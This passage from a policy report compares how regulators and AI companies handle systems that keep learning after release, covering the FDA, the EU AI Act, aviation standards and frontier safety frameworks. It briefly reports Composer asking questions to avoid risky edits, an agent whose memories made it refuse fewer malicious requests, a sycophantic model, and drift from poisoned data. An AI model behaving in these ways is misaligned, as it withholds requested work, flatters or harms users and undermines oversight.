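The best argument for these plans is that the manufacturer commits to a standard before it has a new version to sell, so it can't lower the required detection rate after a disappointing result. But the FDA has to judge the standard in advance, and a poorly chosen one could allow the gradual decline known as bio-creep. A plan also covers only changes that someone foresaw. If a pandemic changed which patients the hospital scanned, a plan for supporting a new X-ray machine would not authorise retraining for the new patients.

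### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting one on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

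Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the documentation to describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

Suppose recruitment software learns from recruiters' choices. Its provider might state that the weight of each of five criteria can move by up to 10%, and that learning will stop if the ranking starts to disadvantage women. A change within these limits would need no new assessment. If the provider stated only that the ranking will adapt to recruiters' preferences, a generous reading of the Act would exempt almost anything the software could learn, but the duty to describe measures for continued compliance suggests a stricter reading. The Act instructs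 the European Commission to issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the recruitment software ranks women too low, recruiters see fewer of them and invite fewer to interviews. The software may then learn that recruiters prefer men and rank women lower still. Freezing the software would stop the bias from growing but would not remove it. The provider could also show recruiters some applicants in random order, which would give the software feedback that its ranking had not shaped.

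The American and European approaches differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA examines a medical manufacturer's plan before authorising it, while the AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, carry out the assessment themselves. The Act therefore relies more on monitoring after deployment. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that could help identify a substantial modification, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

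Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest. There is therefore little or no experience yet of how the exemption for planned changes works.

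### Why aviation is starting with frozen models

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing aviation's first standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their committee told the FAA in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that the first issue covers only non-adaptive models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service.

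Even frozen models are hard to fit into the existing rules. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a requirement it helps meet, but they can't do this for individual weights in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants developers to show that the learning process was sound, an approach it calls learning assurance. According to its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, this means checking that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen.

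Under this approach, the training data must exist before approval. A controller that learns in flight has not yet received much of the data it will learn from, so nobody can check whether those data are representative. The standards committee also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which qualifies if and only if it is correct, so a model that changed on every flight would have to be qualified again each time. The committee says that excluding online learning limits the risk while the technology is new.

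The standard and EASA's guidance also limit what frozen models may do. Aviation ranks functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The standard goes no higher than level C, which covers failures with major effects. EASA's guidance initially sets the same ceiling for models that learn from labelled data, and a ceiling of level D for those that learn from unlabelled data. Both therefore exclude a neural network whose failure could crash an airliner, even if it does not learn after deployment.

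The committee has been working since 2019. A ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft, with a later target date of 31 December 2026. The document's editor is David Redman of AVSI, whose 2020 study of runtime monitors recommended against systems that keep learning in service.

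The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a study of what is missing by June 2027. Covering reinforcement learning would not necessarily permit learning in flight, since engineers can use it to train a controller on the ground and then freeze the controller. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, but it would not necessarily permit learning in flight either.

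The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Manufacturers of learned AI may train an improved version on data from aircraft in service, but every version must go through safety assurance. Aircraft can therefore benefit from experience without learning in flight. For example, engineers used machine learning to develop the risk models in ACAS X, the latest collision-avoidance standard.

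The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a system that learns in operation. The evidence would instead have to cover the learning itself, as the stability proofs for adaptive flight controllers do. The FAA suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. It treats the problem as a subject for research and wants to gain experience first with experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than on scheduled passenger flights.

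EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and accepted public comments until March 2026. The proposal covers models trained on labelled or unlabelled data, and EASA intends to add other techniques later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

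These proposals respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes the rule on feedback loops. The exemption for planned changes is in a different section, so it does not automatically apply to aviation. European aviation could have to address the risks of continued learning without a ready-made way to approve that learning in advance.

### What makes AI companies test a model again

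The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to testing their models for dangerous capabilities. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months.

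OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies in specified situations rather than at fixed intervals. It covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as a major new feature, if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. It also covers minor updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable.

None of these triggers refers specifically to memory or to learning from users, but some would apply to them. A rule based on elapsed time can catch slow changes that no single update would reveal, but it may be too slow, since a product on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through about 880 checkpoints in six months. A rule based on significant changes works faster when the change is large, but it could miss hundreds of small changes if the developer compares each version only with the last.

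The focus on capability is a further limitation. The coding agent that refused fewer malicious requests after storing some experience did not need to become more capable to become more dangerous. Launching a memory feature might count as a significant change under OpenAI's framework. But if an agent's memories later made it less cautious, OpenAI would have to notice before it could decide that the earlier report on safeguards no longer applied.

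Some people inside the industry share these concerns. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that current governance relies too heavily on evaluating models before release. The paper does not set company policy. It warns that a model still learning after release could drift into unsafe behaviour if a malicious user feeds it harmful data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

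A model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Testing the language model alone would not have shown what it could do with those tools. Memory may create the same problem, since an agent can save instructions for using its tools more effectively.

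They recommend asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do over a given period, instead of looking for the limit of its abilities. For an agent with memory, this could mean testing it after a month of realistic use as well as on its first day. They also propose more monitoring after release, and rules for the systems built around models and the companies that provide them. They would still test models before release, and they are cautious about how well monitoring would work because much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

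### A ban, a plan or monitoring

Monitoring is useful for products like Cursor's because real users expose problems that developers didn't think to test for. Cursor used monitoring to catch Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. But monitoring detects a problem only after some harm has occurred, as with OpenAI's sycophantic model.

The harm done before an operator notices a problem depends on how severe each failure is. Suppose learning makes a system fail dangerously once in 10,000 uses, and its operator notices the pattern after three failures. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would fail three times in about four minutes. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each making five flights a day, would take about six days, but the three failures might be crashes. Operators can look for warning signs, such as smaller deviations from the flight path, but this works only if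 the dangerous failures have such signs and someone knows to measure them.

A ban is therefore easiest to justify where a single failure can kill many people and the system can do its job without learning. It also keeps the tested version in use long enough to build up a record. However, a system under a ban can't adapt to conditions nobody foresaw, such as an unusual pattern of damage to a wing. Frozen models can also become less accurate, as the kidney-injury models did over nine years. The FAA's approach reduces the loss of accuracy by allowing updates from the ground, but each update requires new evidence before it can be used.

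Advance approval suits a system that needs to adapt in ways its developer can describe and test, such as screening software that must support new X-ray machines. It is less suitable for a general assistant that learns from millions of conversations, because nobody can list everything it might learn. A developer could still write a narrower plan that allows the assistant to learn users' tastes and the layout of their files, requires a test of its refusals before each update, and specifies when to return to an earlier version. Cursor already has parts of such a plan, since it tests each checkpoint and monitors it in use. Unlike a medical device manufacturer, it chooses its own acceptance criteria and can change them without asking a regulator.
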